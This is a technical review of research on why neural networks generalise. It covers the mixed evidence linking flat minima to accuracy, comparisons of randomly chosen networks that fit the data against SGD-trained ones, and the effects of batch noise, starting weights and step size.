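Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it claims to cover, and that a good average can hide complete failures. They trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as depth, and checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network had the smaller generalisation gap. They repeated this with different random seeds on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, for about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one case in which it was wrong every time. One flatness measure did well when they increased the depth from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5.

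### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

Those studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed adaptive sharpness for larger networks, always comparing networks with the same architecture on the same training points. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

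They found support for neither. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ImageNet, and the sharper networks did better on altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects. Finally, they examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. Their errors on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

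Many of these networks had not reached zero training error, where measures of sharpness are easiest to interpret. So Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. When they pooled ResNets with different augmentation, the correlation between flatness and generalisation was only 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, the correlation was weak or negative even among networks with the same augmentation, and in one case it was −0.68.

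Their explanation is that adaptive sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to help ResNets trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, it can destroy useful pretrained features, so the network ends up flatter but generalises worse.

Recent work has not restored a simple link between flatness and generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen pairs, each combining a sharpness measure with a complexity measure. Well-chosen pairs explained generalisation well across a range of settings, but their success depended heavily on the size of the perturbation, and some failures remained. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation between its new measure and generalisation. Given how earlier measures fared, a strong correlation in one family of networks is weak evidence about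 another. The link is mostly untested in large language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that hardly anyone has studied it for LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune these models by training small additions to their weights.

### More data, sharper minima

Fan and colleagues asked how flatness relates to the amount of training data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it sits at or very near a minimum of the loss surface that those 60 images define. One can therefore compare its flatness on that surface with that of a network trained on the 60 images alone.

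Fan and colleagues measured each minimum with the basin-volume estimate that Huang and colleagues had used to compare good minima with poisoned ones. The estimate averages rⁿ over random directions, where r is the distance from the minimum at which the training loss reaches 0.1 and n is the number of weights. They used 500 directions per network and scaled each weight's movement by the norm of the weights in the same layer or filter.

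On the loss surface for the 60 images, the network trained on only those images had a larger basin than the network trained on all the images, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. The same happened with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. On the loss surface for 50 images, the network trained on only those images had the larger basin, but its test accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 52.8% for the one trained on the full set. So when two networks fit the same examples, the sharper one can generalise far better.

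This contradicts the idea that the flattest solution is the best one, but not the description-length bound, which guarantees that simple solutions generalise only when there are enough examples. With 60 examples and 95% confidence, the bound gives no guarantee for a network that takes more than about 82 bits to describe. A network can be very flat for a loss surface computed from 60 images and still need far more bits than that.

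Adding data shrinks almost every basin, and the basin of a network trained on few images soon disappears because the network gets the new images wrong. The minima that generalise well shrink more slowly, so they become the largest ones left. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), at each data size, the minimum found by training on that much data had a larger basin than the minima found by training on more. The radius of that basin followed a power law in the number of examples, D. For the main MNIST network it was proportional to D^(−0.18), so ten times the data cut the radius by about a third. In a network with about 235,000 weights, that reduces the volume by a factor of about 10^43,000.

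Sharpness does not in itself help a network generalise. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on 6,000 correctly labelled MNIST images plus some wrongly labelled ones. The minima they found had smaller basins than ordinary ones, even when the wrong labels amounted to only about 3% of the original set. The same was true on CIFAR-10, with a few exceptions. Adding wrongly labelled images shrank the basins more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Most sharp minima therefore probably generalise poorly, and the few that generalise very well are hard to find without more data.

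When the data stayed fixed and only the training method changed, the usual link between flatness and accuracy returned. On MNIST, small batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found, and so did SAM. The relationship was much noisier across different random starting points.

### Limits of the volume estimate

As in Huang and colleagues' study, the few widest directions dominate the estimate. It also counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach. Fan and colleagues argue that this matters little for their comparisons because the differences are large. On MNIST, most other summaries of the distances, including the average and the shortest, ranked the networks the same way. The conclusions also held with 50 directions and with a lower loss threshold. The power law is less robust, since lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed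 the MNIST exponent from −0.18 to −0.26.

Rescaling is a subtler problem because it can change a basin's volume. Fan and colleagues calculated that the basin in the two-weight network has the same area from any starting point along the valley, and they left open whether this holds in larger networks. For unscaled directions it doesn't hold in general. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps one basin exactly onto the other and multiplies the volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. The factor is 1 in the two-weight network, which has one weight in each layer. In the MNIST network, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's would multiply the volume by about 2^168,000. Scaling the directions by the length of each layer's weights removes this effect,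 and the main results were similar without it.

The estimate also doesn't show how many basins there are. On a spiral-shaped classification problem and on modular arithmetic, adding data to the larger data sets sometimes led training to minima with larger basins. There may be so many minima with smaller basins that together they fill more space than those with larger ones. But the differences in basin size were no larger than those between random seeds.

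### Grokking

Networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a fixed limit (here 97), often show a delay called grokking, in which training loss falls quickly but test accuracy stays low for a long time before suddenly rising. One might expect the network to move between small minima that generalise badly until it reaches a large one that generalises well.

Fan and colleagues found a case in which generalisation improved as the basin shrank. They trained a network on about a third of the possible sums in an addition task. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the volume of the basin fell steadily. The volume began to fall before test accuracy started to rise. On MNIST, longer training changed neither the volume nor the accuracy much.

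The final network seems to be simple without being flat. Earlier studies of grokking found that such networks end up using the cyclic structure of the problem, which takes little information to describe. Flatness is therefore only one way for a network to have a short description. A network with precise weights can also have a short description if those weights follow a pattern.

### Where the link holds

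For a fixed architecture, training set and kind of data augmentation, optimiser settings that lead to flatter minima often lead to better predictions, if the measure of flatness accounts for the scale of the weights. This is a comparison between training methods, not a general law that flatter minima generalise better. The evidence for it is good for convolutional networks on images and poor for transformers. The claim also applies only to networks at the end of training, because grokking reverses the relationship within a single run.

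Even this limited claim doesn't show that curvature causes good generalisation. Rescaling a network changes its curvature but not its predictions, so a method like SAM can only help by changing the function the network computes, and lower curvature is at most a sign of that change. Such a sign is enough for the view that noisy training favours better solutions, which only requires flatness to distinguish good solutions from bad ones on one loss surface. But the differences in generalisation that flatness tracks can be small compared with the generalisation it would have to explain. With 60 MNIST images, ordinary training raised test accuracy from the 10% expected from guessing to 67.5%, and SAM raised it to 67.8%.

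## Whether randomly chosen networks match trained ones

A trained network's good predictions could come from gradient descent, the architecture or both. Guess-and-check can separate the two because it uses the same architecture and data but draws random weights until the network fits, without using gradients. If these random networks predict as well as trained ones, the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from are enough to explain generalisation. If they predict worse, the shortfall measures how much gradient descent adds.

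Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks roughly match trained ones, but Peleg and Hein later found that random networks do much worse, while a group of physicists found that they often do better. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared different trained networks and different random networks.

### Sixteen images and two sets of starting weights

Peleg and Hein trained LeNet on 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens. With each method they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly, then tested them on the 2,008 zeros and sevens in the test set. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard starting weights, which are smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD's average rose to 96.3% while guess-and-check's hardly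 changed, so SGD made less than a quarter as many errors.

Large starting weights make SGD stop training early. LeNet has five layers of weights, so making every weight five times larger multiplies the output by about 5⁵ = 3,125 (ignoring the bias terms). If the correct class was ahead by 0.01, it is now ahead by 31, and the loss on that image is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, so SGD stops close to the first fit it reaches. This doesn't affect guess-and-check, because the scale of a layer doesn't change which class scores highest.

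A second test used SGD to further train 500 networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already had perfect training accuracy, but the further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. This is the most direct evidence that gradient descent contributes to generalisation, because it compares the same networks before and after SGD. It also shows that networks like those SGD finds are a small share of the networks that fit the training data, since random draws would otherwise have found them more often.

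Randomly chosen networks that fit the training data still do far better than chance. SGD reaches 96.3%, about 46 points above chance, and guess-and-check gets 33 of those points without any training. These figures apply only to this task, and zero and seven are one of the easiest pairs of digits to tell apart.

### Why the loss needs normalising

Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its training data lowers its cross-entropy without changing the classes it predicts, so such a comparison first has to remove the effect of weight scale.

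Peleg and Hein divide the difference between the two class scores by the network's steepness. Let g(x) be the score difference for an image x, and let S be the most that g can change per unit of distance in the input. The decision boundary is where g = 0, so x is at least |g(x)|/S away from it. If the score difference is 6 and S is 2, the image would have to change by at least 3 units before the network changed its answer. S is hard to compute for a deep network, so they use the steepest slope at any training or test image. This slope can be lower than S, so the result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum distance.

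Chiang and colleagues had divided each network's scores by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, which is misleading when networks differ in width. Suppose a network has three layers of 100 units, and each layer passes on positive inputs unchanged. Each weight matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 10 and the product of the three norms is 1,000. With 400 units per layer, each norm is 20 and the product is 8,000. Neither network stretches its inputs, but the division shrinks the wider one's scores eight times as much.

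The choice of normalisation reverses one of the earlier conclusions. Among random fits with the same loss, test accuracy rises with width if one normalises by the weights and falls if one normalises by the slope. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main claims on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

### Width and depth with a few dozen images

They then varied the width of LeNet, from 269 weights to 43,746, and fitted it to up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Even the narrowest network could fit all the images. Among networks trained with SGD, wider ones predicted better. Randomly chosen networks that fit the training images predicted about equally well at every width, apart from a slight gain among the narrowest networks on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network fits the training images also hardly changed with width. A fully connected network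 and a small ResNet gave similar results. The wider networks trained with SGD also had larger margins, which gradient descent tends to increase.

The narrowest network can generalise better than these results suggest. When SGD trained it on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well. The same weights also fit any small subset of those images, so the network has weights that fit a small training set and generalise well, but SGD doesn't find them when it trains on only a few images.

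Extra depth had the opposite effect, and random networks that fit the training data generalised worse with every added layer. Networks trained with SGD did about equally well at all depths on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, but got worse with depth on harder ones such as 3 and 5. Deeper random networks also fitted the training images less often. Because depth hurt both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

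The trends for width and depth were the same with 128 images of zeros and sevens. Guess-and-check could fit that many images only because random networks separate these two digits much more often than coin flips, which would need about 3 × 10³⁸ draws.

### Measuring volume without guessing

For harder tasks or more images, guess-and-check takes too long. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, estimates the same proportions without waiting for a lucky draw. Pakman and colleagues used it on networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1. They wanted g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts by guessing that g is 1 everywhere, and then corrects the guess as it wanders through weight space:

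1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights. Here it was usually between three and nine, which led to the acceptance of about 40% of moves.
2. Compute the training accuracy A′ and test accuracy Q′ of the new network.
3. Accept the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and record the visit.
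5. Once the visits are spread almost evenly over all the pairs, clear the record, replace f by its square root and carry on. Stop when log f has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷.

The third step makes rare networks easy to study. Suppose a million networks score 75% for every one that scores 85%. Once the estimate of g is right, the walk always accepts a move to the rare group and accepts a move back only one time in a million, so it spends equal time in both. The fourth step corrects the estimate by giving a larger g to any group the walk visits too often, which makes the walk less likely to return. As the factor f shrinks, the corrections become finer.

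This gives only the ratios between the values of g, but these are enough to find the accuracy at which the count of networks that fit every training image peaks. The counts fall so steeply on both sides of the peak that a randomly chosen network from this group would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. Guess-and-check would therefore give about the accuracy at the peak if it were feasible to run.

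The method is slow. With 300 or 600 training images, each estimate by Pakman and colleagues took between 11 and 27 days, even though they restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. They split that range into overlapping windows, ran one walk per window on its own graphics processor and let neighbouring walks swap networks.

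### Typical fits that beat trained networks

Ge Zhang had already applied the algorithm to continuous weights in 2022. The task was to separate two arms of a spiral, with 20 training points on each arm, using networks of 116 to 258 weights. Zhang computed the average test accuracy over all weight settings with a given training loss. It was 83% to 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for networks trained with Adam to the same loss.

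Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four machine-learning tasks. They used a method from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test accuracy (or test loss), and they call the logarithm of this volume "entropy". At low training loss, the kind of network that fills the most volume generally predicted better than the networks SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and according to Pakman and colleagues, it disappeared in one task once the network was wide enough.

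Zhang and Yang and colleagues compared trained networks with typical networks of the same training loss, whereas guess-and-check accepts any network that classifies the training set correctly. When the weights have a limited size, as in Zhang's calculation, a network can only reach a low cross-entropy loss if its class scores are far apart. Comparing at equal loss therefore already selects for something like a large margin, and such networks may be a tiny fraction of all those that fit the training set.

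The conflicting results could then both be right. Most random fits have a high loss and predict worse than SGD's networks, while a typical network with a loss as low as SGD's predicts about as well or better. On this reading, gradient descent helps mainly by reaching low loss, and its particular route matters less. But one of Peleg and Hein's results is evidence against this reading. After a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had about the same range of normalised losses as random fits, but they still predicted better than random fits with the same loss.

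The trained networks in the spiral study may also have been a weak baseline. Zhang used one optimiser with one learning rate, and more training improved the results by 2 to 4 points while the comparison stayed at equal loss. Pakman and colleagues describe the SGD networks of Yang and colleagues as highly optimised, so a weak baseline is a less likely explanation there.

The same group has looked for other advantages of typical networks. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two small transformers that added numbers modulo 67 with 100% test accuracy. One had been trained with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), and the other was a typical network from the simulation. They made both memorise 500 extra examples with random labels while continuing to train on the original ones. Accuracy on the original test fell to about 75% for the AdamW network but only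 to about 95% for the typical one.

The typical network also had high-rank layers. One attention matrix effectively used 97 directions, compared with 2 in the trained network. Low rank is therefore not necessary for good predictions on this task, although gradient descent produces it according to several theories.

The comparison rests on one network of each kind, and the ten repetitions varied only the later memorising. The researchers also fixed the overall length of the weights at 30, a value that earlier work had found favourable for generalisation. The randomly chosen network is typical of networks with that weight length, and a typical network at another length could behave differently. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, from the same line of work, argues that ordinary optimisers can get trapped in bad solutions because they lower the loss too fast, much as a liquid that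 cools too quickly turns into glass. Grokking would then be a case where training first reaches a network that generalises worse than a random choice at the same loss.

### From 30 images to 600

Pakman and colleagues suggested that these results differ because Peleg and Hein used very few training images and Yang and colleagues used many more. They tested this on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 or 600 training images.

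The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units, and 75,958 weights. The deeper one has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. These binary networks were trained with BinaryConnect, which updates a continuous copy of each weight but computes the output from its binary version. The table compares the test accuracy at the peak of the random fits with the average for SGD.

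| Data | Network | Random, 30 images | SGD, 30 images | Random, 300 images | SGD, 300 images | Random, 600 images | SGD, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5% | 55.9% | 66.6% | 78.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5% | 46.2% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 72.9% | 80.0% |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9% | 58.0% | 68.7% | 83.6% | 77.1% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
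| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4% | 49.9% | 61.5% | 67.6% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

SGD's lead over randomly chosen networks is smaller with 600 training images than with 30 in all six rows of the table. For the base network on MNIST, it shrinks from 27.4 points to 6.7. The curves of volume against test accuracy also become more sharply peaked with more data. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the influence of the architecture dominates as data accumulate.

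The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. SGD's lead shrinks almost entirely between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it grows by about a point in three of the six rows, well within the variation of up to 8 points between SGD runs. The wider network still trails SGD by 10.2 points on MNIST and 11.7 on Fashion-MNIST at 600 images.

Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink as both methods improve, because there are fewer errors left. With 30 MNIST images, random fits of the wider network made 1.65 times as many errors as SGD, and with 600 they made 1.80 times as many. For the base network, the ratio fell from 1.62 to 1.37. But full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, and reached 88.5% accuracy for the base network on MNIST with 600 images. Compared with full-batch gradient descent, random fits of the base network made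 1.73 times as many errors with 30 images and 2.17 times as many with 600.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the spiral task had only 40 training examples and typical fits still did better than trained networks by 9 to 12 points. That study compared networks at equal loss, and its networks had only 3 to 6 weights per training example. Pakman and colleagues used at least 126 weights per image, so the number of weights per example may matter more than the number of examples. Nobody has varied the two separately. The gap might also close, or settle at a few points, as the number of images grows from 600 to the 60,000 in the full MNIST training set.

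### Binary weights

Binary weights made the counting possible, but they could also change the answer. The best-understood binary model is the perceptron, a single unit that must classify a set of random patterns correctly. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that almost all of its solutions are isolated. If the unit has n weights and the number of patterns is a fixed multiple of n, turning a typical solution into any other solution requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the n weights.

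Some patterns are always close to the boundary. With 10,000 weights, √10,000 = 100 patterns, within a constant factor, are close enough for one weight flip to misclassify them. If each of them stays correctly classified after a flip with probability ½, all 100 do so with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. There are only 10,000 single flips to try, so almost certainly every one misclassifies some pattern.

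Learning algorithms nevertheless solve the problem efficiently, because they find a different kind of solution. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) describes rare regions where solutions are densely packed. These wide, flat regions attract common algorithms and contain solutions that generalise better than typical ones. Each region is far larger than an isolated solution, but isolated solutions are so numerous that a random choice would almost always pick one.

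If typical fits were also isolated in the networks of Pakman and colleagues, binary weights would exaggerate the gap between random fits and trained networks. But their typical fits don't seem to be isolated. The walk accepted about 40% of its moves, each of which flipped several weights, although some accepted moves led to networks with a few training errors. The theorem covers only a single unit, and in a network with a hidden layer and over 100 weights per image, many flips don't change how the network classifies the training images.

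Typical and trained solutions also differ in at least one model with continuous weights, so the difference does not depend on weights being binary. Baldassi and colleagues studied a perceptron with continuous weights that may misclassify patterns by up to a set amount, which makes the problem non-convex. Its typical solutions have many others around them, so they are not frozen. Algorithms nevertheless tend to end in rare, flatter solutions, which generalise better.

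### Random matrices, wide and deep

Experiments can't reach very wide or very deep networks, but theory can analyse them in a simpler model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to reproduce an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The product generalises if it also gives the right values for measurements that the training data don't determine.

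The first theorem applies to networks with an antisymmetric activation, like tanh or no activation at all. As the width k grows, a network found by guess-and-check becomes no more likely to predict well than a random network chosen without using the data, whatever the training data are. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix determine the fourth if the network has one hidden unit, but not if it has many. With one hidden unit, the product W of the weight matrices has rank 1, so its entries satisfy W₁₁W₂₂ = W₁₂W₂₁. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and by the central limit theorem the four entries approach independent Gaussians. The three known entries then carry almost no information about the fourth, so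 a randomly chosen network that fits them fills in the fourth with a random number centred on zero.

Gradient descent avoids this problem in a two-layer linear network with small random starting weights and suitable measurements. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that it reaches a low error on new measurements, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The network therefore provably needs gradient descent to generalise in this case, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for wide networks of this type.

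In the second theorem, depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with normalised Gaussian weights and a target of rank 1, the chance that a random fit predicts badly falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If the second-largest stretch shrinks by 10% relative to the largest with each factor, it is about 0.5% as large after 50 factors, and the product almost has rank 1. Nearly every deep random network is therefore close to rank 1, like the target, and fitting the measurements selects one that approximates it.

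Depth therefore helps because the target is also of rank 1. This is a strong assumption, and the theorem doesn't cover targets of higher rank. The first theorem sets how closely a network must fit the data and then lets the width grow, so it doesn't rule out that networks held to a stricter fit at each width would generalise. The two theorems also use different distributions of weights, since only the second normalises the product.

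Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Random fits found by guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, up to ten layers. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested with linear and tanh activations, but did worse with leaky ReLUs, which the theory doesn't cover. Ordinary ReLUs set so many entries to zero that guess-and-check could not find a fit in a reasonable time.

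### Where the studies agree

The table sets out what happened to random fits and to trained networks when the researchers made the network wider or deeper.

| Study | Random fits, wider | Trained networks, wider | Random fits, deeper | Trained networks, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, spiral | Worse | – | Better | – |
| Peleg and Hein, two-class images | About the same | Better | Worse | Same or worse |
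| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, small matrices | Worse | Good throughout | Better | Good throughout |
| Pakman and colleagues, ten-class images | Slightly better in most cases | Better | Mixed | Worse |

The studies have conflicting results on depth. The matrix theorem assumes linear layers and a rank-1 target, so it gives little reason to expect the same result in ReLU networks that classify images.

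The studies agree more about width. Extra width helped trained networks more than random fits in both image studies, and Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical networks was smaller at greater widths. This is a difficulty for the volume hypothesis, which was meant mainly to explain why ever larger networks succeed. Random fits show that the architecture accounts for much of the generalisation on easy tasks, and that adding weights needn't cause overfitting. But most of the benefit of making a network wider seems to come from how gradient descent uses the extra weights.

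## Whether the optimiser and the starting point matter

If trained networks predict better than typical networks that fit the same data, something in the training procedure must favour the better ones. It could be the noise in SGD, the step size, the rule that turns gradients into steps, or the initial weights. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the architecture and the data fixed.

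### Training without noise

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, trained three small image networks on 10,000 MNIST images, both with batches of 128 and with the full batch. Averaged over six runs, test accuracy was 98.5% with small batches and 97.8% with the full batch for the first network, 97.9% with both for the second, and 98.4% and 96.9% for the third. The noise from small batches therefore improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points, far less than the gap between these networks and ones that fit the training data but do no better than chance on new images.

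MNIST is easy, and on CIFAR-10 full-batch gradient descent at first seems to generalise much worse than SGD. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with SGD, then changed the full-batch recipe step by step until it matched SGD's test accuracy.

| Training method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
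| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, trained longer with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% to 95.68% |

Most of the 20-point gap between SGD and full-batch descent arose because full-batch descent failed to fit the training data. In 300 passes through the images, SGD takes 117,000 steps and full-batch descent takes 300. Limiting the gradient's length to 0.25 reduced the sudden spikes in the loss that large steps cause, and the training loss then came close to SGD's. Only the remaining difference, an error rate of 6.2% against SGD's 4.3%, is between solutions that fit the training data about equally well.

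The penalty that closed this last gap is derived from the finite size of gradient steps. A gradient step goes in a straight line although the slope changes along the way. To second order in the step size η, it ends where smooth descent on a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², would end. For a pass of SGD, the added term is η/4 times the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over the batches, which equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between batches. If two batches have gradients 3 and −1, the square of the full gradient is 1, but the average of the squares is 5. SGD is therefore biased towards weights at which the batch gradients agree, and full-batch descent lacks this bias.

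Geiping and colleagues added the missing term explicitly, computing it over fixed blocks of images. Adding it to SGD as well made almost no difference (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has this bias.

These runs still used random cropping and flipping of the images, which is another source of noise. Without either, the modified full-batch method reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its standard settings and 90.07% with twice the learning rate. When the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed, the starting weights were the only random part of full-batch training. It reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20%.

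This is strong evidence against any account in which generalisation depends on noise. It is weaker evidence against the idea that noise helps SGD, because the penalty measures the strength of SGD's noise and so adds the noise's average effect to the loss. The results are harder to reconcile with the Langevin picture, because these networks do not wander between basins. Adding simple noise to the plain full-batch gradient did not replace SGD's noise either, and changed the accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41% in one version and to 79.25% in another. Liao and Poggio's full-batch networks had 40% test error, against 32% for SGD, but they had already fitted the training data, so this gap probably resembles the last row of the table more than the first 18 points.

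### Starting from a bad solution

Wu and colleagues attributed the success of all these methods to the landscape. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with starting weights drawn from four different random distributions. Every run fitted the training data, and the average test accuracy for each distribution was between 79.1% and 84.6%. They inferred that the basins of good minima take up almost all the space of starting points.

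Six runs per distribution are too few to show that starting points leading to bad solutions are rare. If a tenth of all starting points led to bad solutions, six runs would miss them about half the time. The runs also sample starting points rather than solutions, so the results include the effect of gradient descent. But in the field's wider experience, ordinary random starts almost never lead to terrible solutions.

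Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, chose the starting point deliberately. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label and trained a network until it had memorised them. They then trained from those weights on the original images with the true labels. They did this for four architectures and four image datasets, using plain SGD at first.

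The networks nearly always fitted the true labels perfectly, about as quickly as from a random start, but their test accuracy was much lower. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 56.0% instead of 84.8%, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by as much as 40 points. Using more copies in the first stage lowered test accuracy further. Liao and colleagues had used a milder version of this method for their normalised-loss experiment, and Huang and colleagues had made bad minima by poisoning the loss. Here, the second stage was ordinary training, and preparing the starting point didn't require the true labels.

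Common additions to SGD recovered most of the lost test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Altered copies of images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Altered copies and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
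| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues credit explicit regularisation, but the momentum row doesn't fit that reading well. Momentum is the part of the optimiser that adds up past gradients. At the setting they used, 0.9, a steady gradient moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would without momentum at the same learning rate. Momentum alone reduced the gap to 0.2 points, which suggests that larger steps were enough to leave the bad region. Liu and colleagues also mention that a very large learning rate might have the same effect.

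They also measured how far the weights moved, divided by the length of the final weights. Plain SGD moved the ResNet-18 about 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad start, so it seems to have changed the memorised solution just enough to fit the true labels. With all three additions, the figure from the bad start was 12.4. This overstates the movement, because weight decay shrinks the weights and the measure divides by their final length. Weights that only shrank to a thirteenth of their original length would give a value of 12.

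Different starting points on the same landscape, with the same optimiser, gave results 29 points apart, so the volume hypothesis can hold only for random starts. The experiment also counts against the noise account, because the noise from batches of 128 did not move the weights out of the bad region in 350 passes through the training data.

The explanation based on weight size works better. The networks that generalised badly had larger weight norms, and small changes to the images altered their predictions more easily, which suggests smaller margins. But plain gradient descent did not shrink these weights, just as it does not remove a component along the flat directions in a linear model. Such solutions are consistent with classical learning theory, since a network that still carries traces of memorised random labels should take many bits to describe, but the theory doesn't predict which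 solution training will reach from a given starting point.

### The size of the steps

Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01 therefore can't settle at a minimum where the largest curvature, usually called the sharpness, exceeds 200.

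In the network f(x) = abx with target 1, the sharpness is 200.02 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent with step size η = 0.0105 is stable only up to a sharpness of about 190, so a run that starts close to this solution begins to oscillate across the valley. Each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 1)². This factor is almost 1 while the oscillations are tiny, but as they grow, a² − b² shrinks and the sharpness falls with it. The loss briefly climbs to roughly 10 before the run settles near (9.5, 0.105), where the sharpness is about 181. With a small step size, the weights would have stayed near (10, 0.1).

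Real networks behave similarly. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2021 experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues on full-batch training. The sharpness first rises, then hovers around 2/η, where η is the step size, while the loss falls unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. A larger step size therefore leads to a flatter solution even without noise. For small batches, *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano with showing that the sharpness measured on batches settles at 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss settles lower. So at a given step size, SGD should reach a flatter solution than full-batch descent.

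Favouring flatter solutions doesn't necessarily improve prediction. In the two-input model ax₁ + bx₂, for example, every solution has the same sharpness, so the step size can't favour the ones that predict well.

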